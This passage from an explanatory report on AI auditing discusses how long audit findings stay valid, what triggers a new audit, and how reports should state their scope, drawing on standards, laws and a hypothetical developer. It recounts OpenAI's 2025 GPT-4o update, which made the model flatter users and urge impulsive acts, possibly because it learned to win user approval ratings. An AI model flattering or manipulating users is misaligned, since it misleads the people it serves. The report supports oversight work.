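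The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has the auditor compile a list of model releases from several of the provider's records, draw a sample that includes emergency releases and fine-tuned variants, and check the approvals and tests for each. The auditor also deliberately introduces a change in a model's behaviour to see whether the provider's monitoring detects it and alerts the right people. Finally, the auditor checks that the provider has kept an earlier version known to work and has tested restoring it.

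Another Alliance procedure checks whether customers can keep a specific version or reject an update that affects performance. If the chain's provider offered that control and it worked, the chain could keep Small 3 unchanged while it relied on an audit.

Findings about procedures should also last longer than findings about models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect assurance to decay fast for audits of models, at a medium rate for audits of the surrounding systems, and slowly for audits of governance, where decision-making structures rarely change. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

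### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies this approach to AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must also control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and carry out internal audits. The standard does not set minimum levels of accuracy or fairness for any model.

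An independent certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and readiness, then examines whether the management system works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a narrower surveillance audit, which checks part of the system, along with complaints, internal audits, corrections of earlier faults and significant changes. The organisation must also report significant changes between visits, and the certification body can respond with an extra audit. Before the certificate expires, the certification body carries out a fuller assessment to renew it.

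A certificate can therefore outlast many models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that pace, a company would release about ten models during the term of one certificate, and the certificate doesn't show that any of those models is fair. The chain should also read the certificate's scope, because a provider could certify its rental service and leave out the fine-tuning service that trained the chain's variant.

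AI developers already publish security certifications, including SOC 2 reports. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

### An update that passed its checks

A change record can show who approved an update and which tests it passed, but not how the model now behaves in situations that nobody tested. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

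OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had gone through OpenAI's normal release process, which included automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their doubts. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

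An auditor who checked this release against the four steps above would have found that it met them all, because the update was authorised and reviewed, the tests were completed and the rollback worked.

Looking at each change separately wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. Engineers can usually trace a bad interaction between ordinary software changes to particular lines of code, but no line of code makes a trained model flatter people.

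The user trial was also weak evidence, because one of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials use the same kind of ratings to judge a new model. If the model had learned to win approval, that fault could raise its score in the trial. An auditor should recognise this problem, since an accountant would hesitate for a similar reason to confirm a sales figure with a document from the salesperson whose bonus depended on it.

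A more demanding audit of the process could have caught the gap. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. An auditor could have looked for a release test for each behaviour in the Model Spec and found none for sycophancy. Because this check concerns the design of the controls, an auditor preparing a Type I report could have done it months before the update. The episode is therefore strong evidence against merely confirming that a company followed its steps, but weaker evidence against auditing the change process at all. Even the stricter audit would miss a behaviour that nobody had written down.

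Auditors of AI companies should therefore also test behaviour for each change they sample, by running the same questions on the model before and after the update. This is practical when updates are few. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so an auditor could have tested all five. Testing changes to prompts and filters would take much more work, because companies make them far more often.

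After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative, and to announce even subtle updates. An auditor could test both promises. To test the first, they could ask for every objection testers raised during the period and the name of the person who overruled it.

### New York City's one-year limit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets a fixed period for audits of hiring tools. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit "no more than one year prior" to its use. The law took effect in July 2023.

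*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The groups are defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For women and men, this is the same ratio as in the chain's criterion. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 50% and still meet the audit requirement.

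The one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, although the data may be much older. The city normally requires auditors to use historical data from real use of the tool, but an employer with too little of it can use test data instead. One of the city's examples lets an employer use three years of historical data. Suppose that in each of the first two years 38% of the chain's female applicants and 40% of its male applicants passed. Somebody then changed the prompt, and in the third year 30% of women and 40% of men passed. With equal numbers of applicants each year, the women's overall pass rate is 35.3%, which is 88% of the men's rate. The chain would appear to meet its 80% criterion, although the ratio for the current system is 75%. It could then use that audit to keep using the tool for another year.

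The law also does not separately require a new audit when the tool changes. Facchini objects that the one-year limit relies on behaviour staying stable, and would instead base the timing of new audits on changes in the model. The measurements of drift support this objection.

Readers can't always tell which period a published audit covers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 bias audits published by early November 2024. Some didn't give the dates of their data. Employers and auditors also tended to overwrite old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so an applicant rejected in 2023 might find only the 2024 audit. A simple remedy would be to keep every past audit online with the dates on which it applied.

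In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

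The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, and has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would give the city more complete and accurate audits, but an employer could still comply fully by using an eleven-month-old audit result for a model that its provider had since replaced.

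### A schedule with three speeds

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast what it examines changes. The last column applies their proposal to the chain's provider.

| What the auditor examines | When | Example at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release procedures, security | Once or twice a year | Sample past releases and interview the release committee |
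| Training runs, releases, further training, incidents | After each event | Compare Small 3's answers before and after an update |
| API behaviour, configuration, patterns of use | Continuously, by software | Resubmit fixed test applications and flag unexpected changes |

The lead auditor would combine the results. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when conditions change, much as approval in security certification and aviation already depends on continued compliance. They concede that this is harder for AI, because companies may update AI systems far more often than other regulated products and the systems' behaviour can change subtly. There is also no consensus on which changes should require a new certification.

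They add that severity matters as well as speed of change. The security of the provider's weight store may change slowly, but nobody can undo a theft of the weights, so a yearly visit may not be enough.

This schedule is better than any single time frame, but it might not have prevented the GPT-4o release. An event-based review would have missed the problem if the auditor had used tests like OpenAI's. Continuous monitoring might have caught it within days, but OpenAI did that itself. An outside auditor would have helped mainly by running a separate set of tests and having no commercial interest in releasing the update.

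Internal auditors, the staff or contractors who examine a company's controls and report to its board, could do some of the frequent work. Gomez and colleagues consider internal audit cycles ranging from yearly to continuous. They note that in-house teams expose less sensitive information than outside firms but raise more doubts about independence. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too close to the company to provide credible assurance. A sensible compromise is for internal auditors to review every release and for the outside auditor to repeat a random sample of those reviews.

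### Who pays, and what it does to independence

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments of frontier AI today. The mixed schedule would cost much more than occasional testing, perhaps the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for continuous access. Automation may reduce the cost, but auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

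A contract of that size can make the auditor dependent on one client. For an audit firm that earns $10 million a year in fees, a one-off audit at $450,000 would be 4.5% of its income, while a continuous contract at $3 million a year would be 30%. In other fields, auditors often consider their independence in doubt when a single client provides 10% or 15% of their income. To keep a $3 million contract below 15%, the firm would need more than $20 million in fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers, but a higher limit would leave auditors with more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

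This pressure can exist even when payment doesn't depend on the result, because an auditor may worry about losing future work or access. New York's rule is a useful minimum. It disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the problem remains because the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

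Continuous work also creates a difficulty if the provider relies on the auditor's alerts to catch faulty updates, because the auditor then becomes part of the provider's controls and later has to judge its own work. To avoid this, the provider should run its own monitoring, and the auditor should test that monitoring and keep a separate set of checks.

Brundage and colleagues want to see progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying for audits. At their two highest assurance levels, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They list insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry levy as possible sources, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about how well these work. They see insurers as natural clients for auditors, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But an insurer has little reason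 to pay for tests of harms its policy doesn't cover, and these may include unfair treatment of the chain's applicants.

Business customers have a more direct interest in those tests. If the provider had 3,000 business customers, a $3 million annual audit split equally would cost each $1,000 a year. A voluntary fund would probably fall short, because customers who paid nothing could still read the published results. An industry body could instead collect the money through a small charge on every customer's bills and choose the auditor.

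## Deciding which changes reopen the audit

An auditor who checks a system after important events needs a rule for which events are important. Brundage and colleagues give new releases and serious incidents as examples, but most of the 40 or so changes to the retail chain's system each year are smaller than a release. The chain would have to pay for about 40 reviews a year if every change reopened the audit, but if too few did, it would keep relying on a conclusion that is no longer true.

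### Why AI has no agreed threshold

Accountants can state nearly every error as a sum of money, so an auditor can add up errors in sales, wages and tax and compare the total with one figure. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $20 million, the auditor might start by treating errors above 5% of profit, or $1 million, as material. The 5% is only a rule of thumb, and a much smaller error matters if it turns a loss into a profit.

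AI audits have no common unit for different kinds of change, so an auditor cannot add a three-point fall in women's pass rate to a one-point rise in harmful answers. The same change can matter for one client and not for another, depending on how close each is to its limit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, write that a valid threshold is hard to set in advance without knowing the social context and the application.

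When the auditor and the client settle the scope, they have to agree on a threshold for each finding and decide what to compare with it.

### Cause, effect and approved range

A trigger can depend on the cause of a change, on its measured effect, or on whether the change stays within a range that the auditor approved in advance. For the chain, the three rules might be:

- By cause: reopen the audit after new weights, a new tool or a new purpose.
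- By effect: reopen it if the ratio of women's to men's pass rates falls by more than 2 points.
- By range: reopen it unless the change is on an agreed list and passes an agreed test. The list allows retraining on newer data of the same kind, edits to the wording of job prompts, and a pass mark between 58 and 62.

| Change | By cause | By effect | By range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in a job prompt | No | No | No |
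| The provider retrains Small 3 and the ratio stays at 85% | Yes | No | No |
| The chain raises the pass mark from 60 to 75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter connects a web search | Yes | Only if the test includes the search | Yes |
| The provider loosens a filter without telling anyone | No | Only if the ratio falls and someone tests it | Not until someone notices |

A list of causes can miss a material change, such as a higher pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, which 40% of men and 34% of women reach, and scores for each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Raising the pass mark to 75 would lower the pass rates to about 15.8% for men and 12.3% for women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's would fall from 85% to 78%, without any change to the model, the prompt or the code.

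A great advantage of a rule based on causes is that nobody has to measure anything before applying it, but somebody does have to report the cause. Facchini argues that notice periods can't count as evidence if they appear only in documents the provider can edit. The chain should therefore write the provider's duty to announce changes into their contract, if it has the bargaining power.

A rule based on effects catches changes from any source, including unannounced ones, but only in the behaviour that somebody tests. If the web search revealed applicants' ages, older applicants might fail more often while the ratio of women to men stayed the same.

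An approved range combines the other two rules, because it limits both the kind of change and the result. It takes the most work at the start, since the auditor has to think through the changes before anyone makes them.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves ranges of changes to medical devices in advance. Ordinarily, a manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in the device's original application, and later make the changes in the plan without a new one.

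The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. It also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

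The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance uses hypothetical devices to show when a change, even an improvement, requires a new review. In one example, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retraining succeeds on those terms, the manufacturer can release the new version. If the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

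Another manufacturer has approval to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. It needs a new submission because the test method has changed, even though the plan covers the retraining. If a change fails the plan's tests for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the change out of the device.

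The manufacturer decides whether each later change fits the plan, and can ask the FDA if it is unsure. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, so the manufacturer can't legally ship it between states, and the FDA can seize devices or seek a court order. The guidance isn't binding, but these penalties come from statute.

The chain's auditor could copy most of this. Under a similar plan, the provider could retrain Small 3 on newer data if the new version passed a fixed fairness test before the chain used it. A plan covering every use of Small 3 would be much harder to write, because thousands of customers use it for different purposes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A planned change must also keep the device within its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended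 use.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. The rule of one-third of training compute helps decide who counts as the provider of a modified general-purpose model, not whether a high-risk system needs a new assessment.

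Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) includes a hiring example close to the chain's situation. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

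Schnurr then varies the example until the answer becomes unclear:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift results between groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

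In each case, much depends on what the first assessment covered. Schnurr points out that providers can choose its scope strategically, since a broad first assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. Auditors should be wary of breadth for the same reason. A plan that includes "periodic improvements to the model" covers almost any change, so the auditor should ask what test each improvement has to pass.

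A change in one system can also affect another that nobody has modified. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, and may perform worse. An auditor who judged each system separately might find no substantial modification in either. The chain has a smaller version of this problem whenever its provider updates Small 3, so its auditor should treat a change in any input from another system as a possible reason to reopen the audit.

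The provider decides whether its own change is substantial. For hiring systems, the Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to check either decision beforehand. The chain can't leave this to the company that trained Small 3 because, as Schnurr explains, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a rented general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chain would therefore have to judge an update to Small 3 that it didn't make and may not have known about.

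If the chain wrongly treats a substantial change as minor, it is using a high-risk system without a valid assessment. National authorities can order it to correct or withdraw the system. Under the Act, most breaches of operators' duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules don't yet apply to hiring systems. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason was that technical standards were missing. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers quality management. In June, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. The chain's auditor has a definition to work from, but few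 official examples of which changes count as substantial.

### Common Criteria: maintenance or re-evaluation

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate for a named version. The certificate does not automatically cover later versions.

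To extend a product's certificate to a new version, the developer writes an impact analysis that lists every change and explains how each affects the evidence behind the certificate. If the effect is minor, the certification body can add the new version to the certificate without a full laboratory evaluation, a process called maintenance. If the effect is major, the laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, although it can reuse earlier results for the parts that the changes didn't affect.

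The developer proposes the classification, but the certification body decides, so a developer who calls a major change minor will usually learn of the mistake before the new version is certified. If the certification body makes the same mistake, customers may buy a flawed product that carries a valid certificate. The main strength of this approach over the American and European rules is outside review before release. Under those rules, a regulator may discover a wrong classification only after people have used the product.

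Common Criteria also separates changes in the product from changes in known attacks. Maintenance doesn't repeat the search for weaknesses, so a maintained product may be open to attacks that researchers discovered after the original evaluation. A separate reassessment tests an unchanged product against newer attacks. AI auditors need the same distinction. If somebody publishes a new way around Small 3's filters, a finding about those filters may be out of date even though the provider has changed nothing.

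The impact analysis is harder to apply to AI models. An engineer can often show that a change to a firewall's menus doesn't touch the code that checks passwords, but nobody can yet show from the changed weights alone that retraining Small 3 on newer job applications hasn't changed how it treats women. If an auditor applied the rule strictly, every retraining would count as a major change. In practice, the developer would have to test the model before and after the change to support a claim that the impact was minor.

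### What developers have promised to re-evaluate

Frontier developers set their own triggers for reassessment in their safety frameworks. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a new comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last model to receive one. It defined this as either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

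OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, including some used only by staff. It also covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if they make an earlier report inapplicable. It covers minor updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have grown unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

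The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, is broader. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The reasons can include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses and serious incidents. If a signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

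Companies can rewrite their frameworks, and later versions may set different triggers. Anthropic, for example, has since begun to publish risk reports that cover several models at once. An auditor should attach a dated copy of the framework to the contract and say which version applies.

The re-evaluation triggers in the three company frameworks are mostly meant to detect growth in dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in the same month as its framework, and a trigger of that kind probably would not have caught it, because the update made the model more flattering without making it much more capable. A fall in women's scores would not set off these triggers either. The chain therefore can't rely on the provider's re-evaluations to decide when to reopen its own audit.

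The company also decides whether its own trigger has been met. Breaking a voluntary promise may damage only its reputation, though California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that don't follow their published frameworks. A fine is hard to impose when the promise depends on words such as "meaningful" or "substantial". Anthropic's fourfold increase was easier to check, at least for someone with access to the company's calculations.

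### What Ajarra and Basu prove about updates

Ajarra and Basu ask whether an auditor can predict which updates will leave a fairness result intact. They measure fairness by statistical parity, the absolute difference between two groups' pass rates. For the chain, the difference is 40% − 34%, or 6 percentage points.

In this setting, the company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions and describes the set of models it might switch to. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the current model or know its type. The auditor looks for models in that set whose gap is within an agreed margin of the current model's. Updating to any of these preserves the audited property, even if the new model works in a completely different way.

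The auditor can look for one such model, which Ajarra and Basu call weak auditing, or try to identify all of them, which they call strong auditing. For the chain, a weak audit would find one safe replacement, while a strong audit would produce a full list of them for the provider to choose from.

Yan and Zhang's earlier, stricter approach required the updated model to give the same answers on a chosen set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that a set large enough to prevent manipulation would almost determine the whole model, so the company could hardly change anything. The company has much more freedom if only the gap has to stay the same.

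For a finite list of N candidate models, they prove that a weak audit is possible with a number of samples on the order of

n = (18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

where ε is the margin of error, δ is the chance that the audit fails to achieve it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the provider has 100 candidate versions of Small 3, and the auditor wants to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Then n = (18 / 0.0025) × ln(800 / 0.05), or about 69,700 decisions. With 10,000 candidates it rises to only about 102,900, but halving the margin to 2.5 points with the original 100 candidates takes about 278,800. Giving the provider more choice is therefore cheap compared with asking for a more precise answer.

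The chain receives 10,000 applications a year, so even the smallest of these samples would take seven years of real decisions. The formula has to work for any population of applicants and any list of models, so an ordinary case may need a far smaller sample. In experiments with data on criminal defendants and on students, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple statistical model with a small neural network or a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. They write that the errors stayed below 0.5 points, which doesn't match those results, so the larger figures are the safer guide.

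An infinite set of candidates, such as every model a certain design can produce, needs a different measure of size. Ajarra and Basu define one that counts only the differences between models that affect the gap between groups. Two models that pass the same number of women and the same number of men in a test have the same gap, even if they pass different individuals. The required sample grows with this measure, and weak auditing is possible only if the measure is finite. The measure is never larger than the standard measure of how hard it is to learn a model's behaviour. An auditor can therefore check the gap without learning everything else the model does.

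They also prove that neither weak nor strong auditing is possible for a set of models of unlimited complexity. Real models have a finite number of weights, so this limit doesn't directly apply to audits of actual systems. But the result supports using an approved range. No sample could support a promise that fairness will survive "any update", so the provider has to restrict the updates first.

The guarantee covers only the property in the theorem, which may not be the client's criterion. If an update lowered the pass rates to 14% for women and 20% for men, the gap would still be 6 points, but women would pass at 70% of men's rate, so the chain would fail its criterion. Because the measure ignores direction, an update could reverse the gap and still count as preserving it. The guarantee also holds only if future applicants resemble the sample. Ajarra and Basu leave large language models to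 future work, so the chain should apply the paper's principle but test Small 3 directly.

### Small changes that add up

A threshold also needs a starting point. Suppose the chain reopens the audit whenever the ratio falls by more than 2 percentage points. The auditor found a ratio of 85%, and each of the next ten changes lowers it by 1 point.

| Change | Ratio after the change | Fall since the last version | Fall since the audit |
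|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 84% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2nd | 83% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3rd | 82% | 1 point | 3 points, so the audit reopens |
| 6th | 79% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 10th | 75% | 1 point | 10 points |

If the chain compares each version with the one before, no change exceeds the threshold, so none triggers a review. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's falls below the chain's 80% criterion at the sixth change and ends up 10 points below the audited result. If the chain instead compares each version with the audited one, the third change triggers a review, when women still pass at 82% of men's rate.

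In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare a modified device with both the original and the last modified version, and to describe the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. Anthropic's 2025 rule similarly used the last comprehensively assessed model as its baseline. Comparing a system with its previous version is still useful, because it shows which change caused a problem.

The baseline should move only after a proper review. If somebody glances at the 82%, approves it and makes it the new baseline, the ratio can fall by another 2 points without a trigger. The chain should also set a fixed floor, for example by reopening the audit whenever the ratio drops below 82%.

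### Missed changes and false alarms

A low threshold catches more real problems but also flags more harmless changes by chance. Suppose the chain resubmits the same invented applications to every new version, and even a harmless version randomly decides 2% of them differently from the audited one. Of the year's 40 changes, 38 are harmless and two would each lower the ratio by 3 points.

| Test applications from each sex | Reopen if the ratio falls by more than | False alarms a year | Chance of missing a 3-point fall |
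|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 points | 3.3 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 1.0 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 6.4 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 2 points | Fewer than 0.1 | 9% |

With 2,000 applications from each sex, lowering the threshold from 2 points to 1 cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 5%, but raises the number of false alarms from one a year to about six. A larger test reduces both kinds of error, and is probably the better choice when the applications are invented and the model is cheap to run. The chain needs to resubmit the same applications in every test. If it used new ones each time, even 10,000 from each sex, ordinary differences between applicants would set off a false alarm after nearly one harmless change in five.

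If a review costs $5,000, reviewing all 40 changes would cost $200,000 a year, or $100,000 for each of the two real problems. With the 2-point threshold and 2,000 applications from each sex, the chain would average one false alarm and 1.6 justified reviews a year, costing about $13,000 plus the tests. It would miss a 3-point fall about once every two and a half years, though the moving total and the fixed floor would give it more chances to catch it.

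Besides costing money, triggers that fire too often may lead staff to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. With 2,000 applications from each sex and the 1-point threshold, staff would see about three false alarms for every real one. A provider that has to pay for a review after every update may also put off useful updates, including security fixes. An urgent fix should go out immediately, as long as the provider tells the auditor and the review follows within a few days.

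The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on the harm a missed change could do. If the chain misses a 3-point fall for three months, about 15 of the 1,250 women who apply in that time will fail when they would otherwise have passed. That is unfair to them, but the chain can find their applications and read them again. If a provider misses a change that lets its model help with a biological weapon, nobody may be able to undo the result. For findings of that kind, the auditor should accept many false alarms and test again whenever the system gets new weights, a new tool or a looser filter, even without evidence that anything has got worse.

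## Writing a conclusion that states its own limits

By the time an auditor writes the report, the auditor and the client have agreed on which system the audit covers, in which configurations and over what dates, and on what would trigger a new review. A buyer or regulator who wasn't part of those talks sees only the report. If it doesn't mention fine-tuned variants, for example, the reader has to guess whether the audit covered them, and an optimistic reader will assume it did.

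Facchini describes an audit result as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". If the statement "In March, this model refused 99% of harmful requests" is true, it will stay true, but "This model refuses 99% of harmful requests" may be false by April. The auditor should therefore state the finding in the past tense, with its dates, and then list the validity conditions for applying it to a later day.

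### What existing formats require

The AEF-1 standard, from a group of outside testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, mostly concerns whether evaluators had the freedom and means to do their work. METR, whose staff contributed to it, says it covers independence, access and transparency. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's minimum conditions as access, resources, analytic autonomy and methodological transparency. Brundage and colleagues list evaluator identity, scope, access limits and publication constraints. Neither of the last two lists includes a model version or test dates as a separate item.

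A careful evaluator can still meet the standard and give readers most of what they need. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, discloses the model configurations it could use, its scaffolds and tools, and its period of access. A less careful evaluator might describe the scope only by the model's name.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context of an audit. It includes questions about the exact version, the components the auditor included and excluded, and any scaffolding or tools. Other questions cover which changes would make the evaluation obsolete and how long it should stay relevant without updates. The checklist covers how much time the auditors had, but not the dates of their tests. Staufer and colleagues call it a flexible guide, so an auditor can skip any of these questions.

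They also read 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside testers wrote from 2023 to 2025, and found none that explicitly said what would make its results obsolete. Only seven described the access or resources the auditors had. The sample ends in February 2025, so it can't show whether newer reports do better.

| Format | Version | Configuration | Test dates | What would end the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
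| Audit cards | Yes | Yes | No, only the time available | Yes |
| AEF-1, as summarised by Adan and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues | Not listed | Access limits only | Not listed | Not listed |
| SecureBio's own practice | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes, as an access window | No, but it publishes corrections |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Yes, as a condition of the certificate | Yes, as a condition of the certificate | Not in their list of report contents | Yes |

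Evaluation Cards, an online collection of test results, encourages developers to disclose finer details of the configuration, such as the reasoning budget, output length and harness version. UK AISI says it is still an open question how flexible report templates should be, because evaluations vary so widely. But every evaluation has a version, a configuration and a date, so a template could require those three and leave the rest to the evaluator.

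### One engagement written out

Alder, a hypothetical developer, sells three public models: Alder 4, Alder 4 Mini and Alder 3. Its staff also use two internal models: Alder 5 Preview, an unreleased checkpoint, and Ops, an agent that can run commands on the company's servers. Alder's customers have 40 fine-tuned variants of Alder 4 Mini.

An insurer wants to know how readily these models help with cyberattacks. The parties agree on an audit window from 1 to 31 March 2027. A model passes if the auditor can be 95% confident that it gives usable help with fewer than 1% of harmful requests when its normal safeguards are on. Alder agrees not to change the public models during the window. This makes the results easier to interpret but also makes March less typical of other months.

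The auditor draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from a private pool and sends them to each public model. Alder 4 gives usable help twice, Alder 4 Mini four times and Alder 3 three times. The upper 95% confidence limits are about 0.6%, 0.9% and 0.8%, so all three pass. A model that helped five times would have failed, because its limit would have been just over 1%.

The auditor also tests 15 of the 40 variants, chosen at random, and all 15 pass. By the same calculation as for Small 3's variants, up to 5 of the 40 could still be faulty at 95% confidence.

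The scope paragraph could read:

> We examined whether Alder's models help users carry out cyberattacks. Our findings cover 1 to 31 March 2027. We tested three public models through the business API, under the identifiers alder-4-0127, alder-4-mini-0127 and alder-3-0526, with the system prompts, filters, tools and settings listed in Annex A. We also tested 15 customer variants, chosen at random from the 40 in service on 1 March. For the two internal models, Alder 5 Preview and Ops, we examined access logs and computing records but did not test the models' answers. We did not examine the chat app, because the insurance policy excludes it, or copies on customers' own computers, because we had no way to list them. Alder could not explain 3% of the computing time it used in March. We worked at AI Assurance Level 2, so we assume that the areas we sampled are representative and that Alder did not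 actively deceive us.

The conclusion could read:

> From 1 to 31 March 2027, each of the three public models gave usable help with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in our test pool (95% confidence for each model). None of the 15 variants we tested failed the same test. At 95% confidence, no more than 5 of the 40 in service would have failed it. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that staff used any internal model other than the two named above, or that anyone outside the approved teams used those two. Readers may apply the finding about a public model after 31 March only while its identifier returns the same weights and its system prompt, filters, tools and settings match Annex A. They may apply the finding about variants only while the same 40 remain in service with the same weights and filters. They may apply the finding about internal models only while Alder's list of those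 models and its access rules stay the same. The findings about public models and variants also lapse if we publish notice of an attack that defeats the filters. All the findings expire at the end of 30 September 2027.

The wording about internal models gives limited assurance because the auditor read records but didn't test the models. One report can offer different levels of assurance if the level is clear for each finding. The final date is a precaution against changes that nobody notices. Six months is a judgement, since no one has the data to calculate a better figure.

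### Live certification

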